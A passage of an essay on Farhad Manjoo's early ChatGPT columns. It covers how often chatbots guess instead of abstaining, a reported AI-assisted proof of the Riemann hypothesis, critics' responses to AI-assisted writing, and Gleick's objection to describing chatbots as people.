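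However, Marcus's estimate covers only the cost of writing. A propaganda campaign also needs accounts, an audience and some reason for people to believe it, and a language model doesn't necessarily provide these. Marcus also worried that, however persuasive the text is, people who get every answer in the same authoritative style may take it all as true, or decide that it is all false and ignore it. Manjoo had made a similar argument about forged photographs in their 2008 book, but did not apply it to ChatGPT.

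### Guessing in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI researchers later described humility differently from Manjoo. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Kalai and colleagues call abstaining, or declining to answer when unsure, "part of humility". They compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The newer model made about a third as many errors, but it would score slightly lower than the older one if only correct answers counted.

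To change this incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target $t$ in their instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can then expect a score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. Knowing when to abstain need not take great ability. A small model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while one that knows a little has to work out how far to trust itself.

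The best models of fall 2026 differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, asks models factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, instead of declining, out of those it fails to answer correctly. The rates below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

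| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

These rates cover only the questions a model did not get right, so they do not measure how often it is wrong overall. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest, so it was wrong on about 5% of all questions. A model that got 60% right and guessed on the rest as often as GPT-6.2 Astra did would be wrong on about 24% of all questions.

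Models that know more don't necessarily guess less. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second among all models for the share of facts it got right, but it guessed more than GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon answered ten percentage points more of the questions correctly than Gemini 4 Argon, but its hallucination rate was also higher. Murati was right that the models would improve, but after four years of feedback, some still guess when they don't know the answer. Google's low hallucination rates show that the technology no longer makes this unavoidable, so other developers' high rates depend at least partly on what they choose to reward.

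### What the models now understand

Marcus's claim that the models understand neither the physical world nor the connections between ideas has held up less well. Artificial Analysis reported in November 2026 that models from OpenAI and Anthropic could perform most of the basic tasks in its preview of a robotics test, which measures how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.

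The strongest evidence comes from mathematics. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. A system that only pasted together familiar phrases could not have contributed much to such a proof, since no text contained the argument and one false step would have made the check fail.

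Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the work over months, and he doubted that current AI could have done it alone. He also denied that the result meant human-level general intelligence had arrived. Those are fair points about how independent the system is, but they do little to support the view that such a machine pastes text together without grasping what connects the pieces.

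Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people found the proof almost unreadable. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages.

The proof and the guessing rates are compatible because mathematical answers can be checked against a source of truth, which ChatGPT's reinforcement stage lacked. Lean rejects an invalid proof however fluent it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of dangerous AI, argued in a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the methods should carry over to "anything you can definitely test". Nothing comparable to Lean exists for an obscure birthday or an episode in a film critic's career. On such questions, a model still has to assess whether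 it has the answer, and in late 2026 several of the most capable models guess about half the time when they don't.

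## How readers and critics responded, and what Manjoo wrote next

There are no known letters, reader comments or forum threads about the December column. Two other Times columnists wrote about ChatGPT that month and noticed many of the same things, though neither was responding to Manjoo.

Roose (2022), in *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, called ChatGPT the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public. Like Manjoo, he found it funny at times, but he also noticed that it hedged on politics and got simple math wrong. He relayed a Twitter user's request for a King James Bible verse about getting a peanut butter sandwich out of a VCR, where the absurd idea again came from a person. When Roose asked for the opening monologue of a late-night show, he got old material about Donald Trump leaving the Paris climate accord.

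Roose attributed ChatGPT's evenhandedness partly to its training text, which he thought contained every conceivable opinion. The human ratings that Manjoo described are a more likely cause, since a model trained only to predict text would tend to follow a partisan rant with more partisan text.

Manjoo thought ChatGPT's potential for harm and good was quite limited for now. Roose wondered whether it might be the beginning of the end for white-collar knowledge work, or just a nifty tool for students and jokers, and finished with "We are not ready." They differed largely because Manjoo was judging the chatbot as it was, while Roose pointed out that it wasn't even OpenAI's best model and that GPT-4 would probably arrive the next year.

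Tressie McMillan Cottom, in *Writers and Machine in the Era of AI*, was unmoved by the mimicry that Manjoo admired. She granted that ChatGPT's essays were grammatical and sometimes good syntheses of other people's essays, but found them "so competent and yet so very empty." She argued that voice is a relationship between the reader, the world and the writer, and that ChatGPT can "only mimic a writer." She compared its prose to a Pentatonix song she had heard in a grocery store, which had all its notes in the right places but sounded to her like Muzak. She expected the usual hype cycle, in which a technology raises high hopes, frightens people, catches on and then falls short.

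If voice requires a human writer, no chatbot can have one, and reading its prose can't settle the question. But McMillan Cottom also said that the essays stirred no curiosity or emotion, which people can test. In the 2023 joke study, blind raters found ChatGPT slightly funnier than amateur writers, although an essay has to hold a reader's attention for much longer than a joke does. Pentatonix is a group of human singers, so people can produce this kind of emptiness too.

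Readers who wrote to the Times that winter worried mostly about school, which Manjoo had covered in half a sentence. A blog post signed Tony, on a City University of New York site, reprints a set of letters about chatbots and student essays, none of which mentions Manjoo. A high school senior feared that schools would drop essays to prevent cheating, and that she would lose the assignments that had taught her to think. Another reader complained of "thin gruel" and factual errors in chatbot writing, but expected these telltale signs to fade. A teacher at Phillips Exeter Academy argued that if a chatbot can easily match an essay that earns an A, the teacher wasn't really asking for thought.

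### The April 2023 column

By spring 2023, Manjoo was using ChatGPT at work. In *Already, ChatGPT Is Changing How I Do My Job*, Manjoo (2023) compared it to a buggy jetpack that sometimes crashes but can cut hours of work to minutes. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the comparison on his blog two days before the column reached print.

Manjoo used ChatGPT mainly to find words. In a draft of the jetpack passage, they had written that the thing sometimes "screams". They knew the verb was wrong, so they pasted the paragraph into ChatGPT and asked for others. ChatGPT first suggested "soars". Manjoo also recommended giving it two sections of an article and asking for a transition between them. They wrote that the result probably wouldn't be great, but that even a bad idea can help a stuck writer continue. They imagined editors asking it for headlines and reporters asking it for five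 experts to call.

The column's best advice came from Nicholas Carlson, the global editor in chief of Insider, who told his staff to treat ChatGPT as a semi-reliable source and trust it as much as they would a "blabbermouth blowhard" three drinks into an evening at a bar. When prosecutors indicted Donald Trump, Carlson gave ChatGPT the charging documents and asked for a 300-word summary. He still wanted a reporter to read the whole indictment, but the summary gave him the big picture in the meantime.

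Manjoo had changed their mind about a good deal since December, when they called ChatGPT "quite limited". In the opening paragraphs, excerpted as The New York Times' *Journalist Says 'ChatGPT Is Already Changing How I Do My Job'* (2023), they wrote that they now saw it "less as a dancing pony than as a workhorse" and compared the feeling to first encountering the iPhone, Google search and the internet. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, but little of what Manjoo described obviously needed a better model. The larger change was that Manjoo, who had mostly quizzed ChatGPT in December, was giving it their own drafts in April.

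The April column also answers the question Manjoo had asked ChatGPT in December about what use it was if they had to double-check everything. A writer can check a verb or a transition quickly. Summaries are harder because checking one properly means reading the document, and Manjoo wrote only that ChatGPT picked out the main themes "seemingly reliably". Carlson's approach was sound as long as somebody read the indictment before Insider published anything that depended on the details.

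The blowhard Carlson described is also nearly the opposite of the modest assistant Manjoo had described four months earlier, and was a better guide to what ChatGPT would do. Someone who expected a blowhard would have checked the confident nonsense about Lake Superior, which would have surprised someone who expected modesty.

### Does it reflect badly on the writer?

Some readers of the column shared Manjoo's experience. In the blog post *Two-Player Word Processor*, a programmer guessed that they had consulted a chatbot a hundred times in one day of programming that would otherwise have taken twice as long.

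David Murray, who writes for speechwriters, argued scornfully in Pro Rhetoric's *HackGPT, More Like* (2023) that AI had so far helped only terrible writers, and he counted Manjoo among them. He suggested that the jetpack never caught on because it crashed and burned. He also couldn't believe that a Times columnist had needed software to get from "screams" to "soars", and called this "remedial writing help." He allowed that AI might eventually help competent writers with the occasional touch, but he was still waiting for one powerful example.

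Murray is right that "soars" is an easy word, but professional writers often get stuck on easy words, so one verb is weak evidence that Manjoo writes badly. Manjoo noticed that "screams" was wrong and recognized the right word on seeing it, which is a large part of the skill. Manjoo also said that without ChatGPT they might have used a thesaurus, which few people would criticize.

A better complaint would be that "soars" is what readers expect a jetpack to do. A model that favors likely words will tend to suggest familiar ones, so a writer who always takes the first suggestion will probably drift toward cliché. Manjoo seems to have learned not to settle for the first suggestion. Vo (2025), in *Farhad Manjoo's AI-Powered Writing Workflow for Research, Wordcraft, and Editing*, describes Manjoo looking for a fresher way to write that a mayor had to "pay the piper". They gave ChatGPT the whole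 sentence and explained what the metaphor should do. Most of the suggestions were familiar, but Manjoo thought one, "The devil came to collect", was usable. By then they were also asking ChatGPT whether their openings were too slow. They didn't trust it to find deep flaws in an argument, and they still didn't ask it to write the column.

Manjoo told Dixit in *ChatGPT for Writers* that they often think of half an analogy and can't finish it, and that no tool before ChatGPT had helped with that. ChatGPT now gave Manjoo the kind of help with similes that they had joked in 2020 about wanting from a computer.

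The Volokh Conspiracy's *ChatGPT Will Make Writers Lazy*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, makes a more serious case against the April column. It compares writing to a muscle and argues that people who let ChatGPT find words, write transitions and do the first reading of a document will get worse at all three. The writer's own history is an awkward example, because he grew up typing, never developed good handwriting, and says he has managed okay. He would have to reply that choosing a word is closer to thinking than forming a letter is, which seems right. He also rejects Manjoo's comparison of ChatGPT to an editor, because writers normally do all they can before an editor sees the piece.

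This worry applies much more to beginners than to Manjoo, who had written columns for well over a decade before ChatGPT existed and could tell a good suggestion from a bad one. Blackman (2026), in *AI Freezes The Law Professor’s Scholarly Voice*, describes a professor who trained an AI on all his past publications so that it would write in his style. Blackman notes that established professors can do this but newcomers have no body of work to train on, and he asks how they are supposed to develop a voice.

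### Gleick's objection to talking about chatbots as people

In *The Parrot in the Machine*, a July 2025 essay in the New York Review of Books, James Gleick (2025) looked back at how people had greeted ChatGPT. He complained that they routinely spoke of it and to it as if it were a person, and quoted the expressions "personality traits", "a recognition of its own limitations", "modesty", "humility", "circumspect" and "contrite". He didn't say who had used them, but all of them appear in Manjoo's December column, the first two in the same sentence. Gleick also mentioned claims that ChatGPT had a sense of humor, and he had just quoted Roose's column from the same month. He was very probably quoting Manjoo, although this is an inference.

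Gleick argued against anthropomorphism, which means describing something that is not human as if it had human traits or feelings. He said people do this by instinct. Infants project thoughts and feelings onto stuffed toys, and adults who hear language infer a mind behind it. Companies exploit this instinct by building chatbots that impersonate people, beginning with the word "I", which Gleick called a lie built in by the programmers. He cited a message generated by Google's Gemini, according to which the chatbot would never "deliberately" share something inaccurate and was working on improving. Gleick objected that "deliberately" implies an intention and that people do the improving. He feared that users would defer to software more than they should to a tool, and that counterfeit humans would pollute the culture.

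The Gemini example fits the end of Manjoo's column uncomfortably well. ChatGPT apologized and promised to do its best to be more accurate in future, and Manjoo wrote that if the best AI could do was promise to keep doing better, they would take it. But ChatGPT could not keep that promise itself, since any improvement depended on OpenAI's updates. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) counts displays of self-awareness among a system's humanlike behaviors. By that measure, even the reminders of its limits made ChatGPT seem more like a person.

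The best answer to Gleick comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that the most effective way to predict some systems is to treat them as if they had beliefs, desires and goals. He called this the intentional stance. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) gives the example of a bird that will fly away because it "knows" a cat is coming and is "afraid" of it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that taking this stance implies nothing about what the system is like inside. On this view, when Manjoo called ChatGPT "circumspect", they were telling readers that it would probably avoid taking sides on abortion, which it did. Manjoo also put "understand" in quotation marks when writing about ChatGPT's grasp of the world.

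Gleick used such words himself. He called chatbots plagiarists and wrote that impersonation was their "superpower", although plagiarism and impersonation both involve intent when people do them. He presumably meant these words as shorthand for what the software does, and Manjoo's can be read the same way.

Dennett's defense of describing machines in human terms holds only where those terms help predict what the machine does. "Circumspect" helps predict how ChatGPT handles disputed questions, but "modesty" doesn't help predict its answer about Lake Superior. Manjoo's claim that AI systems make things up because they "get confused" is a poor explanation, since a model can produce falsehoods for ordinary statistical reasons.

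Recent research suggests that some trait words may describe something real in the software. Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model, which *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes. According to this theory, a language model learns to simulate many people and fictional characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* reports that when models were trained further on stories about human characters, the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that detectors could read emotional content from models' internal activity equally well before and after training as an assistant. If the theory is right, "modest" could describe a character that training had selected, and knowing the character would help predict its behavior in new situations. None of this shows that a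 model feels humble, and the evidence doesn't come from the ChatGPT of 2022.

Gleick's practical worry about deference has some support too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier research in which people relied more on models that seemed human. But wording also matters. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's." Hedged wording can therefore protect users from such deference, at least when the answer really is uncertain.

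### The further claim that chatbots do not think

Gleick also wrote that large language models "do not think, and they do not understand." This is a separate claim, because a machine might reason well without being a person, and someone who is sure chatbots never think can still find it useful to call one circumspect.

To support the claim, Gleick cited a 1950 experiment by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Shannon picked a passage from a detective story and had his wife, Betty, guess it one letter at a time, correcting her when she was wrong. She got 69% of the letters right. Gleick argued that ChatGPT extends this method to words and phrases, with far more text and computing power, and that predicting the next word is all it does. But Betty Shannon understood English, and knowing what people keep on desks would have helped her guess "lamp" after "a small oblong reading". Her score shows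 that prediction and understanding can go together, though a machine might predict well without understanding.

Gleick took his title from a paper by the linguist Emily Bender and her coauthors, who called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it stitches together pieces of language by probability, without reference to meaning. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, thinks the paper should have been two, one raising valid concerns about the ethics of AI and the other making the parrot claim, which Gyges considers either irrelevant or completely wrong. Gleick's essay has much the same two parts. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* also argues that merely guessing which word is likely to come next doesn't describe how the models work. That description was already incomplete for ChatGPT in 2022, because the chatbot had been further trained on human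 ratings.

Gleick's examples of grandiose predictions included one by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who expected that AI might be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems as early as 2026. That part of the forecast came true in November 2026, when, as Williams reported, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.
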